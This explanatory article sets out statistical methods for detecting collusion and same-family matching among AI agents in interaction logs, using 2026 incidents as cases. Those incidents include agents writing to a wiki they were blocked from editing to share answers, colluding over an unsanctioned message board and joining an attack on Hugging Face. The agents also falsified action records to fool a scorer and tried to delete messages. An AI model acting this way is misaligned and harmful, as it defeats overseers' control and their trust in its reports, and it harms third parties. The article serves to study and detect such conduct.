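# Measuring collusion and assortative matching among AI agents from interaction logs

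## What is measured, and what else could produce it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as sending messages, editing pages, casting votes and making offers. When many agents work in the same place, the software around them often keeps an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what they did to or with one another. Analysts can test this log for assortative matching, which means that agents with a shared trait interact with one another more often than chance and opportunity would produce. They can also test it for collusion, which means that agents cooperate at someone else's expense for an advantage that their principals (the people they act for) or the rules did not intend. Most of the methods come from research on human friendships and price-fixing cartels.

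The basic unit is a pair of agents, which statisticians also call a dyad (hence "dyadic regression"). A pair has a link if the log records an interaction between the two agents. Agents that run on the same underlying model, or on its close relatives, form a model family. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that launches and instructs it, and one operator may run thousands of agents.

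A hypothetical log covers 40 trading agents, 20 from model family A and 20 from family B. They form 780 pairs, of which 380 are same-family and 400 are mixed. Deals were made by 114 of the same-family pairs (30%), compared with 80 of the mixed pairs (20%). The ten-percentage-point gap could come from a preference for same-family partners, chance, when the agents were running, or collusion among some of the agents.

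Until recently, researchers had little field data for testing such questions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, described most research on AI collusion as either speculative or confined to simple settings. Two incidents in mid-2026 produced logs that outsiders could study. In one, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI models made about 18,000 posts to a little-used German-language wiki. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found the posts and made the data publicly available at collusion.wiki. In the other, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied that incident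 on OpenAI's premises over six days, using more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Outside access to the message board depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

### Pairing up and acting together

People often run two questions together: do agents pair non-randomly, and do paired agents act jointly?

Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to associate "homophily". *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2024) distinguishes outcome homophily, the observed surplus of links between similar people, from choice homophily, the preference that may lie behind it. Group sizes alone can produce outcome homophily without choice homophily. Suppose the made-up log had 30 agents from A and 10 from B, and every pair had the same chance of a deal. Then 480 of the 780 pairs would be same-family, and so would about 62% of the deals, even though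 no agent preferred its own family. In the original log, which does have a gap in deal rates, the figure is only 59%. An A agent would also find 74% of its possible partners in its own family, compared with 23% for a B agent.

A real preference for the same family need not involve joint conduct. Agents might accept offers more readily when the wording resembles their own. Same-family deals would then be more common than mixed ones, even though every agent bargained for itself and no third party lost anything. Collusion can also occur when matching by family is random. Both kinds of pair could deal at exactly 20% while one agent from A and one from B have agreed to quote everybody else an inflated price. The two may have no direct link. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition in which colluders can communicate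 through intermediate agents, so a test restricted to direct links could miss them.

### Definitions of collusion

Nightingale uses a working definition of collusion: agents cooperate to gain an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend. In the case it reports, the developers meant the agents to read the internet and had blocked them from writing to it, but the agents wrote to a wiki anyway and used it to share answers.

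*Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) calls a firm competitive if its price always maximizes its current-period profit, given what its rivals are doing. Under a common definition in economics, firms collude when they coordinate on an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no firm gains by departing alone) that keeps prices above the competitive level. Rewards and punishments sustain the arrangement, because a firm that keeps its price high earns more later and a firm that undercuts the others earns less later. This definition does not depend on how the firms came to coordinate, but in American antitrust cases courts look for an agreement and, in recent practice, want evidence of overt communication. Two sellers who keep prices high just by watching each other can therefore collude in the economist's sense without breaking the law.

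The Nightingale definition compares behavior with what the developers intended, while the economist's compares it with the competitive price. The wiki had no market, so a test for inflated prices could not apply to it. Conversely, two pricing programs that have learned not to undercut each other meet the economist's definition even if their owners hoped they would do that. Not every departure from competition is collusive. Chassang and Ortner point out that a firm with mistaken beliefs about its rivals will also seem to be pricing against its own interest.

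Unlike most other definitions, the Nightingale wording does not mention a victim. Rose and colleagues make harm central to their definition but let outsiders, such as a platform's operator, judge it. They do so because of the message-board incident, in which the agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. No agent ended up worse off, so a definition that required a victim among the agents would not have covered the incident.

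Writers also disagree about whether collusion requires communication. Rose and colleagues hold that agents who do not communicate are only coordinating or cooperating. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of malicious agents on social platforms, also counts tacit collusion, which can arise from shared incentives or mutual adaptation without direct contact. Rose and colleagues treat observing another agent's past actions as a way of communicating, which narrows the disagreement. It is clearer to use a separate term, tacit coordination, for mutually responsive behaviour that reaches a joint outcome without any message or agreement. Such behaviour may or may not cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the line between explicit and tacit may blur for agents whose communication is very unlike that of humans.

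Ideally, Rose and colleagues would add a causal condition that removing some message would have prevented the agent from committing the harmful act. Checking this requires rerunning events without the message, so they settle for a correlation between communication and harmful acts. An analyst who has only a log cannot rerun events either and must also rely on correlations, which can have several causes.

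### Four explanations for a dependence

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) lists six reasons why a boy might jump off a bridge after his friend does. His friend's example may have inspired him. The two may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller-coasters, and a taste for thrills explains both that and the jumping. Or they may both be on a bridge that is collapsing. For a pair of AI agents, four explanations cover most cases.

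Communication is the explanation investigators usually suspect. Agents on the wiki asked one another for answers and pooled results. The evidence that distinguishes communication from other explanations is a message whose content the receiver could not have had otherwise, followed by conduct that uses that content.

An agent can also react to what another agent visibly does, without any message between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts how two simple pricing bots on Amazon adjusted to each other in 2011 until they were trying to sell a biology textbook for $24 million. When one agent is reacting to another, its moves consistently come after the other's, and the reaction disappears when an experimenter withholds or changes the first agent's move.

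Two agents may behave alike because of a common cause, without either influencing the other. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Cam and Sam, who move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly and Sam some months later, and an observer who didn't know about the move might conclude that weight gain had spread from one to the other. Agents may similarly share a model, an instruction or a task. On the wiki, many agents received questions identical to ones that others had already answered, so two matching answers might come from copying or from similar agents working on the same question. Placebo pairs, which resemble the suspected pairs but could not have communicated, help to distinguish these explanations. If their answers match just as often, a common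 cause is enough to explain the matches. Shalizi and Thomas describe a version of this comparison for two people in a human network, Ian and Joey. Comparing Ian with a third person, who is as similar to him as Joey is but has no influence over him, helps to estimate how much of the resemblance homophily produces by itself.

The last explanation is that some pairs had more chances to meet than others. *Homophily in preferences or meetings?* (Alvarez, Pinto and Ponczek, 2022) examines whether similar pupils in Brazilian classrooms become friends because they prefer each other or because they meet more often. In the made-up log, an operator might have launched most of the A agents in the morning and most of the B agents in the evening. To check for this, an analyst can work out the opportunity set, which is all the pairs that could have interacted, whether or not they did. If the gap disappears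 among pairs with equal chances to meet, opportunity explains it.

These explanations can hold at once, and more data of the same kind will not always separate them. Shalizi and Thomas show why, using a hidden trait that affects both whom an agent links with and what it does. If agents i and j are linked, j's past conduct carries information about j's trait, which carries information about i's trait, which helps predict what i does today. So j's past conduct predicts i's present conduct even if neither ever influenced the other, and adding i's own past conduct to the analysis does not remove the problem. Ways to separate the explanations include measuring the trait or making strong assumptions about how it works.

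X is a confounder, which Ogburn defines as something that causally affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Research on AI agents has two possible advantages over research on people. The model family, an obvious candidate for X, may be on record, though the operator's instructions often are not. An operator can also sometimes rerun the agents with one of them changed to see whether the others act differently, a test nobody can run on Joey and Ian.

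### Statistical terms

A null hypothesis is the claim that the effect being tested is absent, for instance that family has no bearing on whether two agents strike a deal. A null model describes what the log would look like if that claim were true. For the made-up log, it might scatter the 194 deals over the 780 pairs without regard to family. About 95 deals would then fall on same-family pairs, compared with 114 in the log. The p-value is the probability, if the null model is right, of a result at least as extreme as the one in the data. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that this null model fits the data badly, but it doesn't show which rival explanation should replace it.

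The direction of a significant result also matters. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examined every pair of edits made to the same wiki page within 24 hours, leaving out the least active agents and a few general-purpose pages, and counted how often the two edits came from different agents. The null model reshuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times. Different agents accounted for 88.55% of the 27,162 pairs, with a p-value of about 0.001, but this share was lower than reshuffling would predict, so it is not evidence of coordination. Murtuza's interpretation is that agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on. Yet 4,320 edits, 31.6% of the full set, contained the vocabulary of agents relaying information to one another, so communication was common on the wiki and the co-editing statistic was a poor way to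 detect it. Murtuza also cautions that the test had limited power, meaning a limited chance of detecting a real effect of moderate size.

The null hypothesis for collusion is broader than the one for matching. Rose and colleagues state it as "no group colludes", against the alternative that at least one group does. Forty agents form 780 pairs but about 1.1 trillion groups of two or more. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful against every possibility.

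A regression coefficient is the difference in an outcome associated with a one-unit difference in one explanatory variable when the other explanatory variables are equal. Here the outcome is 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal, and the variable "same family" is 1 for same-family pairs and 0 for mixed pairs. With no other variables in the regression, the coefficient on "same family" is 0.10, which is the ten-point gap. If the regression also includes the number of hours that both agents were running, the coefficient becomes the gap between same-family and mixed pairs with equal overlap. If it falls to nearly zero, most of the original gap came from the launch schedule.

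The standard error describes how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value if the data were collected again. Analysts commonly add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval, a range that would cover the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the made-up gap, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points and an interval from about 4 to 16. But that formula treats the 780 pairs as independent, when the same 40 agents produced them all. Ogburn explains that positively correlated observations are partly redundant, so the true standard error is larger than the one the formula gives.

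## Turning a log into a table of pairs

An interaction log usually has one row per event, such as an offer that agent A01 sent to agent B01 at 14:03. Tests for matching need one row per pair, with columns for what the two agents have in common and for whether they interacted. A few rows from the made-up log of 40 trading agents could look like this, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| First agent | Second agent | Same family | Hours both running | Deal |
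|---|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | A02 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| A01 | A03 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| A01 | B01 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A01 | B02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B01 | B02 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The whole table has 780 rows, and every agent appears in 39 of them. The last column is 0 for the 586 pairs that never made a deal, of which 266 are same-family and 320 are mixed. A log of deals doesn't include these pairs, so the analyst has to add them. Without them, the analyst can't tell whether the same-family share of the deals is high.

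Before building the table, the analyst has to decide which names belong to the same agent, which pairs could have interacted, what counts as a link, what period to cover and when to discard data. These decisions are easy in a made-up log but were hard in the real logs from 2026, where some of them changed the results a lot.

### The wiki data

The agents first managed to write to the German-language wiki on 24 May 2026, and initially posted lists of links. On 16 June they started messaging one another in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

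Murtuza loaded the public release and counted 4,579 pages, 14,591 revisions (saved versions of a page), 19,913 events such as deletions, and 3,103 labelled identities. The release is a partial record of the site. The wiki reliably keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, so short replies may be missing, and a short reply is often the best evidence that a message arrived. The investigators who published the data also removed all human traffic except moderators' deletions, so an analyst can't check whether ordinary users would have produced similar patterns and has to accept the investigators' judgement about which edits came from agents.

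Published counts of the activity disagree. The investigators report about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, and they attribute about 17,000 edits to agents on the main wiki alone. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits. The release contains 14,591 revisions, and Murtuza's analysis covers 13,692 of them, by 3,102 agents. Posts on other sites and edits that the wiki did not keep may explain part of the difference between 18,000 and 14,591. The name counts may differ because the labels merge some variant names or because some names occur only in lost edits. Murtuza repeats the larger figures alongside the smaller ones without explaining the gap, and the published numbers are not detailed enough to reconcile them.

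This discrepancy is large for a pair table. The 3,103 labelled identities form about 4.8 million pairs, while 3,700 names would form about 6.8 million. Almost all of the extra two million rows would be zeros, so every link rate would fall.

### Who counts as one agent

The wiki agents chose their own names, so one agent could use several and two agents could choose the same one. Many names described the agent's task, so two agents may have similar names only because their tasks were similar. Some names also contained a date, as in "OAIResearchMar26", but each agent had apparently received a different, randomly assigned date, so sorting the agents by these dates would give a meaningless order. Network addresses don't help either, since Murtuza found only five distinct values in the release's address field, each belonging to a single agent.

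The model family is also uncertain. According to Nolan, roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Attributing the rest to OpenAI depends on other evidence, such as the Microsoft Azure addresses from which nearly all the edits came. If every agent ran on OpenAI models and the release doesn't distinguish between them, the table has no mixed pairs and nobody can use it to test for matching by family. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident are more useful here. The larger of the two sets that Wijk and colleagues received contained 1,074 transcripts from an internal OpenAI research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

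Wijk and colleagues had trouble identifying agents even with full transcripts. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Two different agents with the same task used it. Some agents also lost recent memory when their computing environment reset, and one found messages it had sent but could not remember sending. Counting that agent once seems right when testing who had the chance to meet, but there is a case for counting it twice when testing whether information passed between two agents, because after the reset it knew only what it could read.

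Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that launched in January 2026, raises a different problem because the people behind its accounts are often hidden. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days and counts any account with at least one post or comment as an active agent. There were 6,159 active agents by this definition, far fewer than the number of registered agents on the site's own counter. Because agents use the site through a programming interface, one operator could make many accounts post on a timer. If one person set up 50 accounts to post the same advertisement every hour, the log would contain 1,225 pairs of accounts with identical text and matching times, all resulting from that person's decision.

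Holtz's data has plenty of text that might have such an origin. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. One cryptocurrency advertisement appeared 2,050 times. But duplicates can also come from agents copying one another or models getting stuck in a loop. Holtz says it is difficult to tell coordinated spam from this kind of malfunction without further analysis.

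If the operators are known, the simplest remedy is to add a "same operator" column to the table and look at those pairs separately. Suppose one operator ran five of the A agents in the made-up log, and all ten pairs among them struck deals. Without those ten pairs, the same-family rate drops from 30% to 28% (104 of 370) and the gap drops from ten points to eight. If the operators are unknown, an analyst can run the test once on the original accounts and once after merging accounts that post identical text. A result that appears only in the first run probably reflects a few busy operators.

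Some logs avoid the problem because one organisation runs everything. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* describes a nearly complete export from an experiment in which agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared a virtual environment since April 2025. Each agent's identity and the developer of its model should be clear. But the agents share a group chat where all of them can read every message, so the chance to meet varies much less from pair to pair.

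### Which pairs could have met

Restricting the table to the opportunity set can change the result. Suppose that in the made-up log ten A agents ran only in the morning, ten B agents ran only in the evening, and the other twenty agents ran all day. If a deal requires both agents to be running, 100 of the 400 mixed pairs could not have made one. Dividing the same 80 mixed deals by the remaining 300 pairs raises the mixed rate from 20% to 26.7%, which shrinks the gap between same-family and mixed pairs from ten percentage points to 3.3.

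An agent on a wiki can learn from another without running at the same time, because it can read a page the other left days earlier. The later agent can learn from the earlier one but not the reverse, and this opportunity ends when a moderator deletes the page. A careful table would therefore have two rows per pair, one for each direction, and would count an opportunity only if the page still existed while the later agent was active.

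On Moltbook, far more pairs of agents were conceivable than realistic. Holtz's reply network has 5,981 agents and so nearly 36 million possible links from one agent to another, of which under 0.2% occurred. Most of the rest probably never had a serious chance. The site had a single post on 27 January and about 7,400 on 30 January, and no agent is likely to have read more than a fraction of them. Holtz also left out 178 agents who had posted but had neither commented nor received a reply. As he says, this makes little difference to measures of how well connected the network is. It matters more for a test of matching, because it removes about 1.1 million pairs that all have a zero in the last column, and agents who get no replies may not be spread evenly across model families.

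If agents seek out pages where others of their own kind are active, a table restricted to pairs that shared a page would hide some of the preference that the analyst wants to measure. It is usually safer to define opportunity by things the agents didn't choose, such as when the operator launched them and which sites they could reach. Things they did choose, such as which pages they visited, can go in separate columns.

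One such column for the wiki would record whether two agents had the same question, since those pairs had the most to gain from talking. Murtuza found at most one agent for each value of the release's "round id" field and concluded that the field was internal bookkeeping, so an analyst would have to recover the questions from the text of the posts instead.

### What counts as a link, and over what period

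Holtz links one agent to another when the first replies to something the second wrote. This rule links 63,246 pairs in at least one direction. Only about 6,900 of those pairs replied to each other, so a stricter rule requiring replies both ways would discard almost nine-tenths of the pairs. Even a reply may be weak evidence that two agents are in conversation. 93.5% of comments received no reply, and Holtz points out that many agents reacting separately to one prominent post can look like a community in conversation.

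On the wiki, Murtuza used two signals, either of which could serve as a link between agents. An edit counted as "coordination" if a different agent had made the previous edit to the same page within 24 hours, and as "communication" if it used the agents' relay vocabulary. Coordination applied to 61.9% of edits, about twice as many as communication. About 63% of the coordination edits contained none of the communication vocabulary, and 27% of the communication edits did not count as coordination. Neither signal shows that one agent had read what the other wrote, because the release includes saves, deletions, probes and reversions but no page views.

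Wijk and colleagues had the agents' own transcripts as well as the message board, so they could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. They still had to decide what counted as one message. The part of the board they analysed contained 1.2 million entries, of which about 1.05 million were fragments of 5,855 files. Counting each entry as a message would turn one file into 179 messages on average, and any two agents that had exchanged a file would appear to communicate far more than they did. Recording only whether a pair had any contact avoids this, but it treats one message and a thousand as the same.

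The choice of period also affects which agents are linked. A typical task on the wiki gave an agent about 15 minutes for the first question, then perhaps 45 minutes of waiting, then about a minute for each later question, so many agents may have finished within a few hours. A 24-hour window therefore links agents that never ran at the same time. This is reasonable for testing whether information passed along a page, but misleading for testing whether two agents were working together live. The incident's dates are also open to interpretation. The time from 24 May to 2 July is just under six weeks, the length Murtuza gives. Nolan writes of roughly two months, which fits better if the count starts on 11 May, when the agents tried to edit a different wiki.

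Short time windows require accurate timestamps. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, this test over-represents stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Such estimates are accurate enough for a one-day window almost everywhere, but not for a claim that one agent acted 20 seconds before another.

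### Faults in joining, labelling and filtering

Murtuza reports several mistakes in his first analysis of the wiki. Most produced zeros or very small numbers with no error message, and a hurried analyst could have reported those as findings.

| Fault | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Page names differed between files | 0 of 5,217 deletions matched to a page | 3,969 matched |
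| Software guessed the format of timestamps | 3 of 903 lost in a test file | 0 lost |
| Each edit could have only one label | 0 edits in four categories | 3.02%, 0.69% and 0.45% of edits in three of them, still 0 in the fourth |
| Keyword list used generic words | 33 messages found | 4,320 found |

None of the page names matched at first because one file called a page "--help" and another called it "dse/--help". The match rate of zero didn't show why, so Murtuza printed five names from each file and compared them. About a quarter of the deletions still have no match. A separate error dropped three of the 903 rows. Their timestamps were valid, but the software inferred one format for the whole column and turned values in any other format into blanks, and a later step removed rows with blanks. The loss is small, but it isn't random if the dropped rows come from agents with an unusual clock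 format.

The single label was a problem because the program checked its rules in a fixed order and stopped at the first that applied. The coordination rule came early and fitted most edits, so the program never reached the rules for adaptation (editing a page within a week after a deletion), exploitation, persistence and probing. Murtuza replaced the single label with separate yes-or-no columns, so that one edit can have several labels. The later figures also depend on his other corrections. The count for persistence, which means restoring a deleted page, stayed at zero until he noticed that the release had no events of the type "recreate". He then used a field that linked edits to the deletions they reversed, and identified 62 edits by 53 agents. The other party in all 62 was the wiki's human moderator, so a table that includes the moderator as an agent would count 62 edits that defied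 the moderator as links between colluders. The count for probing is still zero because the records of probes include neither a page nor an agent.

The keyword list had words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", which the agents seldom used. Murtuza grew suspicious when he added 3,175 edits, including those to the wiki's busy front page, and the total stayed at exactly 33. He read a sample of the posts to learn what terms the agents actually used. "Relay" occurred in 2,868 revisions, references to numbered rounds in 3,058 and signature lines in 3,592. He then checked 132 of the edits that the new list had picked out, and each contained at least one of the terms he trusted most. This check gives some evidence about false alarms, but measuring how many messages the new list still misses would require a sample of the edits it did not pick out.

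The order of the steps caused another fault. Murtuza had first removed agents with few edits, a common way to reduce noise, and only then looked for pages that agents had edited after a deletion. This removed every page edited only by occasional visitors, even though the search was meant to find agents that turn up once to restore a page. He now computes every column on all 13,692 edits and then filters only for the analyses that need it. The filtered set, which leaves out agents with fewer than five edits and a few general-purpose pages, has 6,467 edits by 606 agents. The filter removes about half of the edits but four-fifths of the agents, which reduces the number of possible pairs from about 4.8 million to 183,000. Correcting the order did not produce any matches by itself, because the page names were still mismatched.

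### Missing and false entries

Correcting the pair table cannot recover contacts that the log never captured. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the investigators have added ten more websites to their account of the wiki incident since it first appeared. A group of volunteers believes it has traced similar activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this has not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites have no known link to any company. One volunteer found such sites by having his own AI agent search for the odd names and stock phrases in the wiki data, a method that can only find agents that write like the ones already in the data. A zero in the wiki's pair table therefore means only that two agents had no recorded contact on that wiki. They may well have met elsewhere.

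To estimate how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. An early version of this check suggested that their first set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30%. With about 1,300 transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the final set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps or broke off early. The investigators believe that only a small minority of communication took place outside the board, but pairs that preferred other channels may differ from the rest, even if overall coverage is high.

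A second weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face comes from such a reading. The investigators took some time to notice that the AI readers had overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them, though they caught no instance of this. If a model fills in a column of the pair table, such as "joined the attack", people need to check a sample of its answers, including some of the "no" answers.

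Agents had also falsified the record of some actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer. But the search missed at least one agent that had done the same, so the true share is probably higher, and a skilful falsification might leave no trace. An interaction that appears in two separately kept records, such as a transcript and the message board, is therefore better evidence than one that appears in a transcript alone. The board may be incomplete too. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but by 19 July agents had gained access that probably made deletion feasible, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July.

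## Testing whether agents mix at random

With a complete pair table, an analyst can test whether same-family pairs have more links than they would if agents mixed at random. The test needs a statistic that summarises the mixing and a null model that shows how much the statistic varies by chance. The null model needs the most care, because on the wiki a mistake in setting one up was enough to produce a highly significant but spurious finding of coordination.

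### The assortativity coefficient

The usual starting point is a mixing matrix, in which the entry eᵢⱼ is the fraction of all links that join an agent of type i to an agent of type j. In the made-up log, 57 of the 194 deals join two A agents, 57 join two B agents and 80 are mixed. Deals have no direction, so half of the mixed deals go in each of the two off-diagonal cells:

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
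| A | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.5 |

The row total aᵢ and the column total bᵢ are the fractions of link ends that belong to type i. They are equal here, but can differ in a log of messages, where one end sends and the other receives. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines the assortativity coefficient as

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

The first sum is the share of links that connect agents of the same family. The sum of aᵢbᵢ is the share expected if link ends were paired at random. For the made-up log, r is (0.5876 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.175.

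An assortativity coefficient of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means that every link stays within a family. The lowest possible value depends on the number of families. It is −1 for two equally active families but only −1/3 for four, because random mixing among four families already pairs agents from different families most of the time.

Newman reports an r of 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study, and 0.586 for conference among college American football teams that played each other in the 2000 season. An r of 0.175 is modest by comparison. A high r need not reflect anyone's preference. College teams, for example, play mostly within their conference because the schedule is organised that way.

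Newman estimates the error in r by removing each link in turn and adding up the squared changes in r. This gives about 0.07 for the made-up log but, like the textbook standard error, does not account for many deals sharing an agent.

### Families of different sizes

Suppose the log had 30 A agents and 10 B agents, with the deal rates still at 30% for same-family pairs and 20% for mixed ones. There would be 144 same-family deals and 60 mixed ones on average. Nothing about the agents' behaviour has changed, yet two of the three obvious summaries move:

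| | 20 A, 20 B | 30 A, 10 B |
|---|---|---|
| Same-family share of deals | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Assortativity coefficient r | 0.175 | 0.12 |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a deal in same-family pairs by the odds in mixed pairs. In the original log, these odds are 114 to 266 and 80 to 320, so the ratio is about 1.71. When one family grows, the number of same-family pairs changes, but deals and non-deals change by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Moody (2001) chose the odds ratio for this reason when comparing racial segregation in friendships across American schools, since a measure that depended on a school's racial make-up could have created a relationship between diversity and segregation by arithmetic alone. The average log odds ratio in his data was 0.51, an odds ratio of about 1.67. It fell to 0.23, an odds ratio of about 1.26, after he used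 a statistical model to account for factors such as shared clubs, school grade and mutual friends.

Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, simulated networks in which the tendency to link within one's own group stayed fixed at 0.8, and found that r dropped from 0.6 towards 0 as the minority shrank. In their GitHub data, where 6% of the coders were women, r for gender was 0.04. They propose dividing each cell of the mixing matrix by the product of the two groups' shares of the population before calculating r. This raises the GitHub figure to about 0.15. For the log with 30 A agents, it gives 0.17 (after rescaling the cells to add up to 1), close to the original value.

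However, the odds ratio is stable only if the two families have similar deal rates among themselves. Suppose two B agents make a deal 10% of the time and each A agent in a pair doubles that rate, so a mixed pair makes a deal 20% of the time and two A agents 40%. With 20 agents in each family, same-family pairs would make deals 25% of the time and mixed pairs 20%, giving an odds ratio of 1.33 even though no agent favors its own family. With 30 A agents and 10 B agents, the odds ratio would rise to 2.37. The assortativity coefficient handles this case better because it accounts for A agents making more deals. With families of equal size it is −0.02, about what chance would give.

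Karimi and Oliveira give an example in which minority members have a tendency of 0.8 to link within their group, majority members have a tendency of 0.2, and r is zero. They consider this misleading because the two groups behave so differently. But members of both groups favour minority partners by four to one, so zero is a reasonable answer to the question of whether similarity matters, though a poor description of who links with whom. Reporting the three rates (A–A, B–B and mixed) next to any single coefficient avoids the problem. *Measuring Segregation in Social Networks* reviews such measures by listing properties that a measure might need and checking which measures have them.

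### An agent cannot match itself

Under Newman's formula, the expected share of same-family deals in the made-up log is half, which is slightly too high. An agent cannot make a deal with itself, so an A agent has 19 possible partners in its own family and 20 in the other. Of the 780 possible pairs, 380 are same-family, so random mixing gives an average of 48.7% same-family deals and an average r of about −0.026 rather than 0.

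The difference is negligible with 40 agents, but not in small groups. Suppose a platform puts agents in rooms of four, two from each family, and they can deal only with others in their room. Each agent then has one possible partner from its own family and two from the other, so 33% of deals would be within a family by chance. If 50% of the logged deals were within a family, agents would be choosing their own family much more often than chance, but an analyst who expected 50% would conclude that they had no preference.

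Economists who study peer effects, such as whether people perform better alongside good colleagues, call the same problem exclusion bias. Before estimating such an effect, they often check that people were matched at random by testing whether a person's ability is correlated with that of their peers. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2007), in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, studied professional golf tournaments, which assign playing partners at random among players of the same category. The best golfer in a category can only play with someone worse, and the worst only with someone better. Random assignment therefore produces a negative correlation, and testing for a correlation of zero can miss real sorting of good players with good players. Guryan and colleagues point out that this affects many typical peer-effects regressions and suggest correcting for it by including the average ability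 of everyone else the player could have been matched with.

A permutation test avoids the bias without a formula, as long as the shuffles produce only pairs that could have occurred. Agents then can't be matched with themselves in the shuffled data, just as they can't in the real data, so the distribution from the shuffles is centred on the value expected under random mixing.

### What a null model holds fixed

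Every null model randomises part of the log and keeps the rest fixed. A significant result means the randomised part mattered, so the choice of null model determines what the analyst can conclude.

| Null model | Keeps | Randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All links and the size of each family | Which agents belong to which family |
| Fixed activity | Each agent's family and number of links | Who links with whom |
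| Shuffling within time or task | All links and the family mix in each time slot or task | Family labels within a slot or task |
| Quadratic assignment | The full pattern within each of two pair matrices | Which agent in one matrix corresponds to which in the other |

The simplest test is to shuffle the family labels. For the made-up log, this means repeatedly assigning 20 A labels and 20 B labels to the 40 agents at random and counting the same-family deals each time. If the agents are about equally active, the count averages 94.5 with a standard deviation of about 6, and it reaches 114 or more in roughly one shuffle in a thousand. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the links between agents, so the shuffled data have the same busy agents and tight clusters as the original log.

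A label shuffle can assign the busy positions to either family, which is a problem if A agents really are busier. In the example where an A agent doubles the chance of a deal, a label-shuffle test would reject random mixing given a large enough log, even though similarity plays no part. A null model that fixes each agent's activity avoids this problem. The best known is the configuration model, which cuts every link in half and joins the halves at random, so each agent keeps its number of links but gets new partners. The assortativity coefficient, r, includes this comparison. According to *Interior--Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026), r is a rescaled form of modularity, which measures how much more links stay within groups than the agents' activity would predict.

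When a test treats each item as separate evidence, one prolific agent can make a habit look common to the whole population. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) used language models to code 1,706 Moltbook posts for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what they are owed. These claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal events and 3.0% of posts about no event, an odds ratio of 4.35 with a p-value of 0.0001. However, one author had written 46% of the claims in the legal posts. In a regression designed for sparse data, the effect shrank and the p-value rose to 0.11. The study analyzed posts rather than pairs of agents, but the same problem can arise when testing pairs.

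Fixing activity can also hide some of the preference for partners in the same family. If A agents make many deals because they have found partners they like in their own family, their activity is partly a result of the matching. Randomizing deals with activity fixed also breaks up clusters, so a log with many groups of three agents who all deal with one another may look non-random for reasons unrelated to family.

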